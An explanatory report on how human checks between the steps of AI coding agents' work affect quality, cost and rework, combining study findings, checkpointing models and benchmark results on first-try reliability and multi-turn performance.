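# Human course correction in AI-assisted engineering: how checking between steps affects the result

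## What it means to correct AI work between steps

In AI-assisted engineering, course correction is human input between the steps of a task that changes what the AI does next. A person checks the work partway through and fixes what has gone wrong before the AI continues, rather than judging only the finished result. This report examines how such correction affects the quality, cost and safety of the result, and when it has no effect or does harm. Most of the evidence comes from software, so most of the terms do too.

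### What a coding agent does in one turn

A coding agent is an AI system that works on software tasks by reading and editing files, running commands and reacting to the results. According to *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its coding agent, the agent gathers context, takes action, checks the result and repeats this process until the task is complete. If asked to fix failing tests, it might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Because the agent uses each result to choose its next step, an early misreading can carry through everything that follows.

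A turn is one user message plus everything the agent does before it stops or someone stops it. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a developer asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something that should work. The developer then decides what to do next. Turns vary widely in length. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 logged sessions with coding agents, the median turn in Claude Code took about 20 seconds, while one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. A developer who speaks only between turns may therefore wait less than half a minute for a chance to correct the agent, or about an hour if the turn is unusually long.

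Between steps, the developer can inspect an intermediate state, such as a plan, a partial change, a test result, or a log of the agent's actions.

### One request, two ways of working

In one-shot generation, the developer gives the AI the whole task in one request and judges only the finished result. In incremental work, the developer splits the task into parts and accepts each part before starting the next.

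In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers use an early-2025 agent on open bug reports and feature requests in code they already knew, and saw both one-shot and incremental approaches. They call the one-shot approach high risk, high reward, because the developer has almost nothing left to do if the agent's fix is complete but otherwise has to understand a large unfamiliar change before repairing it. Incremental work reveals mistakes sooner but takes more attention. Developers who worked incrementally wrote an average of 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 for the one-shot group, and more often read the existing code themselves. An incomplete one-shot attempt tends to turn into incremental work, even if nobody planned it.

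Now suppose a developer has a site with a long list of pictures and types "add pagination". The developer has numbered pages in mind, with a row of links at the bottom. The agent builds infinite scroll, where more pictures load as the visitor nears the end of the list. Nobody has made a coding error here; the word covers both. (The example has a real counterpart in the session logs of Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*.)

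If the agent first writes a plan that includes loading the next batch of items when the visitor reaches the bottom of the page, the developer can type "no, numbered pages" and lose only a few minutes, because no code has been written yet.

If there is no plan but the developer works in parts, the first part might be the server code that sends pictures in batches. Infinite scroll only needs the next twenty pictures after the current one. Numbered pages need a way to jump straight to page 7, and they need the total number of pictures to determine how many links to show. So the first diff (the lines a change adds and removes) is already wrong, but only in one file, and discarding it means losing perhaps thirty lines.

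In the finished feature, the server code, the page, the loading indicator and the tests are all built on the same assumption. The tests check that scrolling loads more pictures, and they all pass. The developer discovers the problem by looking for the page links. To fix it, the developer has to read the whole change to decide what to keep, and also change any later work that depends on the feature.

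This assumes that the developer notices the mistake. A plan to "add pagination to the picture list" repeats the ambiguity, and most people would approve it. The missing total in the diff is a clue only to someone who knows why numbered pages need one. The mistake is easiest to find in the finished feature, where one look is enough, but fixing it then takes the most work. The detection rate, the share of existing faults that a check catches, can therefore be lowest at the early steps, where catching a fault would save the most work.

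Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of a correction's timing without relying on anyone to notice the problem. They removed a piece of information from a task description, let an agent start work, and inserted the missing piece at a fixed point between 10% and 90% of the way through. On code-repair tasks where the missing piece was the goal, as in the pagination case, a late correction was worse than an early one but still much better than none. The success rate (at least one success in three attempts) was 86% when the goal arrived at the 10% mark, 71% when it arrived at 90%, and 46% when it never arrived. The rates in between did not follow a steady trend, which is unsurprising with 21 pairings of task and model. Across all kinds of missing information in these tasks, wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4, partly because the agent had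 done more work before a late correction.

Short tool-use tasks of 6 to 20 actions were an exception. Stating the goal early gave 78% success, while stating it 70% of the way through gave 39%, about the same as never stating it. This is probably because a short task leaves no room to recover from a wrong start.

### Where a person can step in

Developers can first correct the agent's work when it proposes a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files, and the developer can change the plan before the agent carries it out. Planning adds overhead, so Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends skipping it when you could describe the diff in one sentence, but planning when a change touches several files. The pagination request touches several files, so by that advice it warrants a plan, even though it sounds simple enough to skip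 one. Developers do seem to correct the agent at this stage. Baumann and colleagues found that in the turns users interrupted, the agent's last action was leaving plan mode 14.7% of the time, although that action makes up about 0.1% of all actions.

Once execution starts, the agent may show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow an action before the agent carries it out. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Because each prompt covers a single action, it works well for deciding whether the agent may delete a folder, but it is nearly useless for judging whether the agent is building the right thing. If the agent is adding an unwanted feature, such as infinite scroll, each edit looks fine on its own.

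Most people using Claude Code also no longer see these prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced a new default for most of its subscription plans, in which a second model reviews actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. That model would also allow infinite scroll, because it isn't dangerous. Developers on the default setting therefore have to correct misunderstandings at some point other than these prompts.

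An interruption stops the agent while it is working on a turn. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running command, and the agent waits for instructions. The developer can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which picks it up as soon as the current commands finish, before its next step.

After the agent makes a change, the developer can review the diff and accept or reject it, often piece by piece. Kumar and colleagues found that their developers rejected code changes only about 10% of the time and mostly preferred to ask for improvements. Asking for improvements is one form of pushback, a message after a turn that corrects what the agent did, rejects it or reports a failure. Under Baumann and colleagues' three categories, "I meant numbered pages" in the example would be a correction, "undo that" a rejection, and "the list no longer loads" a failure report.

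Last, the developer can go back to a saved state and start again with a better instruction. Claude Code makes this possible by copying each file before editing it. Because it copies only files, rewinding does not undo a database change, a call to an outside service or a deployment, so checking beforehand matters most for those actions. Commands on the developer's own machine can also do lasting damage. One participant in the study by Kumar and colleagues had to abandon an issue after a long run of the agent's terminal commands corrupted the working environment. Participants returned to a saved state in only 15% of issues, though one thought that going back was often wiser than asking the agent to repair its own mistakes.

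### What counts as a better result

The measures of quality in this literature do not always move together, and a useful correction can make one of them look worse.

The easiest check is whether the code passes its tests. But tests cover only what their author thought of, and infinite scroll will pass the tests written for it even if the user wanted something else. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which the share of tasks counted as solved by GPT-4 dropped from 12.47% to 3.97% once people inspected the patches by hand. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but code can still pass its tests without being ready to merge into a shared codebase if the tests leave something out.

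Whether the result fits what the person wanted is more relevant but harder to measure. Kumar and colleagues asked the developers in their study whether they were satisfied enough to submit the change to the project. One said of a fix, "it works, but its not really what I want". Baumann and colleagues scored the success of whole sessions from 0 to 100. When two people rated the same 90 sessions, their agreement was about 0.50, where 1 is perfect.

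Baumann and colleagues measure the share of code kept in two ways. *Coding efficiency* is the number of the agent's lines that end up in the commit (the saved change to the project) divided by all the lines the agent produced. *Code survival rate* has the same numerator but divides by the agent's lines that remained when it finished, so it ignores lines the agent rewrote. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines for infinite scroll, the developer objects, and the agent deletes 60 of them and writes 70 new ones for numbered pages. The developer commits all 110. The survival rate is 110/110, or 100%, and the coding efficiency is 110/170, or 65%. Both measures would be 100% if the developer had never noticed the mistake and had committed the original 100 lines.

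A high share of kept code can reflect good work by the agent or careless review by the user. In vibe coding, where the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of what the agent produced, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the person and the agent both contributed code. Baumann and colleagues warn that less scrutiny might explain the higher rate.

To measure security, they run Semgrep, a program that matches source code against known dangerous patterns, on the project before and after each commit, and count the new findings per thousand added lines. The findings are suspicious patterns that have not been confirmed as vulnerabilities, and a third of them come from a single rule about how automated build scripts refer to outside code.

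Time and cost are usually reported per hundred committed lines. The cost is the price of the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The time is the length of the session minus any pause of more than two minutes, so it leaves out much of the time developers spend supervising the AI. For example, a developer who silently reads a diff for ten minutes adds nothing to the total. Dividing by lines also makes a wordy solution look cheaper than a compact one.

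### Why a difference in outcomes is hard to read

People choose how closely to supervise an agent based partly on the task. One developer told Kumar and colleagues that they trusted the agent to come up with the changes for a contained issue, but had to point it in the right direction for issues spread across the codebase. This is sensible, but it can make comparisons between closely and loosely supervised work misleading. In the invented numbers below, close supervision raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on easy tasks and from 40% to 50% on hard ones, but developers mostly use it on the hard tasks.

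| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left alone | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Close supervision | 19 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 59 of 100 |

Task difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice to supervise and the outcome. Because of this, anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that supervision does serious damage.

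Skill can confound the comparison in the opposite direction. Kumar and colleagues report that developers succeeded on 83% of the issues they tackled incrementally and 38% of those they handed over whole. If incremental work attracted the harder issues, as that developer's habit suggests, the true benefit is larger than this gap. But the developers who worked incrementally also included expert knowledge of the code in more of their requests for code changes (64%, against 47%), and people who know the code better might have done better under any method. The 33 issues are too few to separate the two effects.

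People also make more corrections when a session is going badly, so the number of corrections may partly reflect the number of failures.

Studies avoid these problems when someone other than the user assigns the conditions. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 participants use both a coding agent and a more hands-on assistant, in random order and on the same type of task, so neither the participants' skill nor their taste in tasks determined which tool they used. The two tools differ in more than the amount of supervision, though. Gulati and colleagues fixed the moment at which the missing information arrived, and benchmarks with a simulated user, in which a language model plays the person giving instructions, allow the same kind of control. In these setups, however, no real person has to notice anything. Mathematical models also avoid confounding, because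 their error rates are assumed.

Surveys, observation, session logs and case reports have no such protection. Researchers can adjust for what they have on record, as Baumann and colleagues do for the type of request and project when they compare costs. Session logs do not record how carefully the developer read the diff, so studies that rely on them cannot adjust for it.

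## Mathematical models of errors and checks

A mathematical model of checking shows how much a check would be worth at any given rates of error and detection, and which of those rates matters most. The rates themselves are assumptions, so the model is not evidence of how often agents go wrong or how often people notice.

### A chain of steps that one fault can spoil

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability e, and a single error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the agent completes the task correctly with probability (1 − e)^n. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time (e = 0.02) therefore completes a 50-step task correctly only about 36% of the time (0.98^50).

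Suppose a person now checks the work after every block of k steps. A block is sound with probability q = (1 − e)^k, and the person always accepts a sound block. If the block is faulty, the person notices with probability d, the detection rate, and has the agent redo the whole block. If the person misses the fault, they accept the block and nobody checks it again.

Let s be the probability that the block the person finally accepts is sound. Either the first attempt is sound, with probability q, or the person catches a fault, with probability d(1 − q), and the agent starts the block again with the same chance s as before. So s = q + d(1 − q)s, which rearranges to s = q / (1 − d(1 − q)). The task succeeds only if all n/k blocks are sound:

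success = [q / (1 − d(1 − q))]^(n/k)

The expected work follows in the same way. Let a be the expected number of attempts at one block. There is always one attempt, and with probability d(1 − q) the person sends the block back and the count starts again, so a = 1 + d(1 − q)a, or a = 1 / (1 − d(1 − q)). Each attempt takes k steps and there are n/k blocks:

expected work = n / (1 − d(1 − q)) steps

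For the 50-step task with a 2% error rate, these formulas give:

| | Detection rate | Success | Expected steps of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 36% | 50 |
| One final check | 80% | 74% | 102 |
| A check every 10 steps | 80% | 80% | 59 |
| One final check | 30% | 45% | 62 |
| A check every 10 steps | 30% | 48% | 53 |

If the detection rate stays the same, checking earlier mostly saves rework. With 80% detection, going from one final check to five spaced checks raises the success rate by only 6 percentage points but cuts the work by over 40%, because each fault the person finds means redoing 10 steps instead of 50. Checking after every step would raise the success rate to just 82%, because the agent makes about one fault per 50 steps and a person who checks each step only once misses a fifth of the faults, whatever the schedule.

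The work column leaves out the time spent checking. Checking only at the end takes about 2.0 checks on average, counting repeats, while checking every ten steps takes 5.9. The extra checks save time overall only if each takes less time than about 11 steps of the agent's work. That condition can easily fail when a step takes seconds and a careful check takes minutes.

The assumption that early and final checks catch the same share of faults is also the most doubtful one in the table. Small changes may be easier to judge, so a developer who finds 80% of the faults in a ten-step change might find only 30% in a finished change of fifty steps. The final check would then give 45% success and the early checks 80%, for about the same amount of work.

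But sometimes the finished work is easier to judge, as in the pagination example. With 30% detection along the way and 80% at the end, the developer who checks only early has a 48% chance of success, and the one who checks only at the end has a 74% chance. Doing both is better than either. Checks every ten steps followed by a final check, all at 80% detection, give 95% success for about 70 steps of work. This assumes that the final check catches 80% of the faults the earlier checks missed, but a person who misread a problem the first time may well misread it again. The section on approvals and code review covers what share of faults people actually catch.

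### How long to wait between checks

The chain model takes the spacing of checks as given. To choose the spacing, let T be the working time between checks, C the time one check takes and M the average time between faults. For each minute of work, checking costs C/T minutes. Faults arrive once every M minutes, and if a fault stays silent until the next check, the agent has to redo the whole interval, which costs another T/M per minute of work. The total is

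C/T + T/M

The derivative of C/T + T/M with respect to T is −C/T² + 1/M, which is zero when T = √(C × M). If a check takes 2 minutes (C = 2) and the agent makes a mistake once an hour (M = 60), the best interval between checks is √120, or about 11 minutes.

This result comes from fault-tolerant computing, where operators of long computations periodically save their state so that a failure doesn't force them to start over. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the original version, √(2 × C × M), for failures that the operator notices at once. In Young's example, a save took 15 seconds and failures came every 14.72 hours, so the best interval was 21 minutes. The formula includes the 2 because a crash happens halfway through an interval on average, so only half an interval's work is lost. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A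 survey on checkpointing strategies*, show that the 2 disappears for silent errors, since the computation continues to the end of the interval regardless. In their version, C is the time needed to verify the state plus the time needed to save it. For a developer whose tool saves files almost instantly, C is nearly all verification time.

The best interval grows with the square root of the agent's reliability, so an agent that is four times as reliable needs checks only half as often, every 22 minutes instead of every 11. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total overhead by only a quarter, so a rough estimate of M is good enough. However, the formula is an approximation for cases where T is much shorter than M, and 11 minutes out of 60 only loosely meets that condition.

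Saving often can leave a developer with no sound state to go back to, if only the latest few saves are kept and errors are found late. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) models a machine that keeps only its three latest saved states, with errors detected about 18 minutes after they happen. When a save takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk of finding an error in all three saved states during ten days of work is about 1 in 2,600. When a save takes one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes and the risk rises to 1 in 2, because the three saves cover a much shorter period. The paper's remedy is to verify a state just before saving it, so that at least one saved state is always sound.

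If there is enough storage to keep every saved state, unverified ones are still useful for finding where a fault came in. Aupy and colleagues mention using a binary search, which means checking the middle saved state, then the middle of whichever half contains the first error, and so on. Searching fifty saved states this way takes about six checks. A late check therefore loses less work than the table suggests, since the agent can restart from the last good state and keep the sound steps before it. However, the person has to be able to recognise the fault in a half-finished state.

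In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model when people should check an AI agent's work. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, edited images and did other computer tasks. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and had it redo everything from there. The model assigns a time to each of these activities and a chance of success to each step, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time. In one five-step example, every activity takes the same time and the steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. The resulting schedule includes checks after the second and third steps but none between the last two.

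Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people, who each did tasks both with the intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, a much smaller saving than the 43 steps in the table, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The agents were simulated, with a planted error and a fixed speed. The result is evidence that the trade-off exists and that a model can find a decent balance, but we can't infer from it how often real agents need checking.

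### Whether errors build up over a task

In the models so far, a fault spoils the result but doesn't make the next fault more likely. Work on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, shows what can happen when one mistake leads to others. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) start from a result that two of them had proved earlier. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into, then over T steps it can make as many as T²ε more mistakes than the expert, on average.

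The square arises because the learner has seen only situations that the expert reached. One mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it may get every remaining step wrong. A mistake at the first step can therefore lead to up to T wrong steps, one at the second step to up to T − 1, and so on, and these add up to a total proportional to T². With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.4 extra mistakes over 20 steps and 1.6 over 40. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so a better proof could not remove the square from the bound in general.

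Ross and colleagues' remedy, which they call DAgger, is to let the learner act, have the expert label the correct action in each situation the learner reached, add those labels to the training data and train again. They tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., among other problems. The bound then becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the task. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

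This theorem is about training, and the finished program can run without an expert present. It therefore doesn't prove that a developer who corrects an agent turns quadratic growth into linear growth. Only u carries over to supervision, because a correction can put the work back on course only if recovery is possible. Developers can usually undo a bad edit, but they may not be able to restore a deleted database. The next section covers the evidence on whether an AI model's earlier errors cause later ones.

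Data on long tasks might be expected to settle the matter, and for a while they seemed to point to the simple chain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how agents' success falls as tasks get longer, using the time a human needs as the measure of length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per human-minute fits these results about as well as METR's own curve. This is the formula (1 − e)^n with very small steps. It gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete two-hour tasks 25% of the time. (The half-life in the worked example is 34 steps.)

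Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its half-life, and for 99% about a seventieth. The measured gap is somewhat larger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original study, found that the 80% lengths were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones. On long tasks, people did better than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but their measured success rate at twelve hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but also that mixing people of different ability would produce the same curve.

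In early 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a curve that let the failure rate change with time, and for every model the rate seemed to decline during the task. The curve's shape parameter, which is 1 for a constant rate and lower for a declining one, was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, an agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 74% of fifteen-minute tasks, compared with 25% and 84% at a constant rate.

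Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. If some tasks have a high constant failure rate and others a low one, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the easy kind, and the combined curve will flatten even though the failure rate never changes within any task. The flattening therefore doesn't show that agents are safer to leave alone once they have got through the opening of a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of the kinds fitted to METR's data cannot rule out even a failure rate that rises within each task.

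Zhao gets around this by using repeated runs of the same task. At a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the agent should succeed on both short runs as often as on the single long one. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, and the two short runs will match a single task shorter than two hours. In METR's newer data, they matched a task of about 1.6 hours for the median model. No model showed clear evidence of a declining rate, and for five leading models in the older data, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the evidence favoured a rising one.

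That conclusion is fragile. On the subset of the newer data where the human times are estimates, the match was almost exactly two hours, as a constant rate would predict. The method also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. If tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent, the numbers would look the same even if errors did not build up.

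Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that if failures become rarer as a computation goes on, the gaps between saves should get longer. If failures become more frequent, the gaps should presumably get shorter. The data on AI agents don't firmly support either pattern, so spacing checks equally is a reasonable default, with adjustments for steps that are risky or hard to undo.

### Requirements that appear only in a draft

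All of these models assume that the person knew from the start what a correct result would be, but often people don't. Someone who asks for a list of pictures split into pages may realise only on seeing it that the newest pictures should come first. The agent made no mistake, and the person could not have stated the requirement earlier because it hadn't occurred to them.

Some requirements occur to a person only when they see a draft. Unlike the other reasons to check between steps, this one remains as agents' error rates fall, as a small addition to the chain model shows. Suppose 30% of tasks have such a requirement. One-shot success is then at most 70%, even with a perfect agent. For the agent in the worked example, it is 70% of 36%, or 25%. Reducing errors can raise that rate to at most 70%. Going higher would require agents to get better at guessing the missing requirements or asking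 about them.

This is an argument for seeing a draft early, which is different from checking often. A person may not think of the missing requirement when reading a written plan or thirty lines of server code, but probably would when looking at a rough page with ten pictures on it. A finished version would also reveal it, but the change would then take more work.

There is little evidence that people discover new wishes while checking an agent's work. One of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study said that if the agent had stopped partway, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were", which sounds more like clearing up a misunderstanding. Their hotel-booking task is a better example. The agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections, and participants had trouble saying whether this was an error. Presumably they had not decided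 how much a better location was worth to them before they saw the choice.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real errors are not independent. Young noted in 1974 that they often come in bunches, because people believe they have fixed the cause of a failure when they haven't. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If half of them have an error rate of 0.5% per step and half have 3.5%, the average is still 2%, but unaided success rises from 36% to 47% because the easy tasks succeed much more often. Someone who can tell which tasks are hard should do most of their checking on those.

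Dependence is a bigger problem for the chain model's assumption that a redone block has the same chance of success as the first attempt. That is plausible if the error was a slip, but not if the agent misunderstood the request. An agent that takes "pagination" to mean infinite scroll will build infinite scroll again if the developer just tells it to try again. With 80% detection, the developer would see five attempts on average before accepting a faulty one by oversight. A correction that explains what is wrong should do much better than a fresh attempt, so the formula overestimates the effect of a bare rejection and underestimates that of a good explanation.

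The chain model also leaves out false alarms. If the person rejects a sound block with probability f, the acceptance probability per attempt becomes q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − d), and the expected work is n divided by that probability. With f = 0.1 and checks every ten steps, success falls from 80% to 78% and the work rises from 59 steps to 65, which is tolerable. The problem gets worse as the agent improves. If the agent errs on one step in a thousand, it completes the 50 steps unaided 95% of the time, and the same checks produce about 12 false alarms for every fault they catch.

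Those false alarms do no harm beyond wasted work if the agent's second attempt is as good as its first. But someone who wrongly believes there is a fault may tell the agent to change something that was right. Suppose one false alarm in five adds a fault this way. For the one-in-a-thousand agent, five checks would then add a fault to almost 10% of the tasks while removing faults from about 4%, so the developer would do better not to check. The one-in-five figure is invented, but its exact value doesn't change the general point that a check must be more accurate to do any good when there are fewer faults to find.

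Finally, agents repair many of their own mistakes before a person sees them. If the agent fixes half of its faults this way, the effective error rate falls to 1% and unaided success rises to 61%. Adding a final check with 80% detection then gives 88% success and takes 73 steps of work, while checking every ten steps gives 90% success and takes 54. Early checks still save work, but they raise success by only 2 percentage points, compared with 6 when the agent repairs nothing itself.

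Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with those of a later model and found that the later one was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. They also found that agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. This suggests that self-repair removes some kinds of fault more than others. An agent can react to a crash or a failing test, but a wrong reading of the request may produce no such signal, so misunderstandings will make up a growing share of the faults left for people. Expecting self-repair can also make people worse at finding faults. In three trials in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants saw that a cooking game had gone wrong but overlooked the original error, because the agent had carried on and they assumed it would correct itself.

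### When a machine can check the answer

If a program can recognise a correct final answer reliably and with little computation, d is effectively 1. The formula then gives 100% success with or without intermediate checks. In the example, checking only at the end takes 137 steps of work and checking every ten steps takes 61, so intermediate checks by a person save the machine some work but do not improve the result. Since the machine's time is usually much cheaper than the person's, it makes sense to let the agent fail and try again.

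On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematics problems from an internal model that had worked with practically no human course correction. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems attempted at 4,000, and reports that the model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. The model therefore produced something worth publishing on about one problem in eleven. A developer would stop using an agent that delivered one working feature in eleven, but a low rate is acceptable in mathematics as long as sorting good proofs from bad ones takes little effort. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

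The sorting was only partly automatic. About 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The correctness of the rest depended at least partly on other forms of review. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 others that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

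Lean confirms that a complete proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement is the problem mathematicians were asking about. Nobody had yet done this for the new results when Leech and colleagues wrote. The check takes far less time than reading the proofs, and it guards against the same kind of mistake as in the infinite scroll that passed all its tests.

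## Tests of AI models revising work without a person

A person has little to correct if an agent's first attempt is nearly always right, and even less if the agent can also repair its own mistakes. Tests without a person measure how often the first attempt is right and how well agents repair their mistakes. They also show how another round of work can make a result worse.

### How good the first attempt is

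The better agents of early 2026 got most things right on the first try when given a detailed specification for a small web application. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, collected 90 runs in which agents built the same retrospective board, a shared page where a team posts cards about a finished project and drags them between columns. An evaluator checked 14 criteria by hand. Each criterion earned 3 points if it passed on the first try, 2 if it passed after one corrective prompt, and 1 if it never passed, for a maximum of 42. Runs with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 41.

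That average doesn't show how much work needed correcting, because a criterion that fails and then passes still earns two of its three points. Agents passed 92% of the criteria on the first attempt across all 90 runs. But each run has 14 chances to fail a criterion, and only 30 of the 84 Claude Code runs that Mehta compares needed no corrective prompt.

The most common failure was in deployment. The application had to run in a container, a sealed package holding a program and everything it needs, and in 44% of runs it failed to do so at first. All 40 of those containers worked after one corrective prompt, which described only the symptom and gave no advice on fixing it. So the evaluator contributed no engineering skill in these cases, just an attempt to run the application on another machine and a report of what happened. (The evaluator used Windows, while some agents may have worked in a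 Unix-like shell, which could account for some of the failures.)

More reasoning before the agent handed over its work removed most of these faults. When Mehta raised Opus 4.7's reasoning effort by one setting, the share of runs that were perfect on the first try rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18, and the number of corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3. The extra cost was between 9% and 29%. Giving the agent a tool for testing the page in a browser cost more than the extra reasoning and didn't help, because most faults were in installation and packaging, which the tool couldn't test. But when the instructions included an added paragraph asking for a polished design, only 1 of 6 runs at the higher setting was perfect, compared with 6 of 6 without it.

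This result comes from one application and one evaluator, and stronger models have come out since. Deployment was also a weak point in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), which set a harder task: packaging several services and connecting them into one working system. A single agent managed this for 4 of 11 applications. Some of the failed systems lacked a database they needed. According to the paper, an agent deep in the details of a build can mistake progress on one part for success of the whole. A separate program exposed the failures by sending traffic to the finished system.

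### Requests that arrive in pieces

A developer who corrects an agent between steps is also giving it instructions in instalments, and language models perform worse that way than when they get the instructions in a single message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and solving elementary arithmetic problems. In one problem, the model has to work out how long a boy will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one by one.

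Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, since models scored 95% as well as with the original when they received the same pieces as a list in one message. Scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guessing at missing facts, and then relied too heavily on those answers when the facts arrived.

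Those models date from early 2025 or before. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss had fallen only to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost just 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used 750 questions that require combining several facts and still found a widespread loss, but for some systems much of it came from rewording the question as a set of clues, before any conversation. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75–100% of the loss, which suggests that the problem is more a learned behavior than a fixed limit. The training somewhat reduced the smallest model's single-message performance.

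Developers who notice a misunderstanding still have reason to speak up, because their alternative is to say nothing, and Gulati and colleagues found that late information was usually much better than none. The comparison with a complete instruction does not apply to that choice, since these developers did not give one. Laban and colleagues also distinguish these conversations from ones where each turn is a self-contained subtask, on which models do better. Incremental work resembles the self-contained kind if the developer fully specifies each part before the agent starts on it.

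How the developer delivers a correction seems to matter. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it received the whole instruction at once and 59% when the pieces were spread across the conversation. Restating every piece in a last message raised the score to 77%, recovering about half of the loss. When the same list was given at the start of a new conversation, GPT-4o scored 91%. After a serious misunderstanding in a chat, starting again with a corrected request is probably worth the trouble.

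### Whether one error causes the next

In the chain model, an error does not make the next one more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a table matching common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured how often the model got turn 100 right. They counted a turn as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

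The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. With a clean history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy also fell as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues' explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

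Models that reason before answering did not show the effect, at least in the Qwen3 family. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since leading coding agents now use reasoning models, this form of error build-up may have mostly disappeared. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect, but asking the model to check its own answers did not fully remove it.

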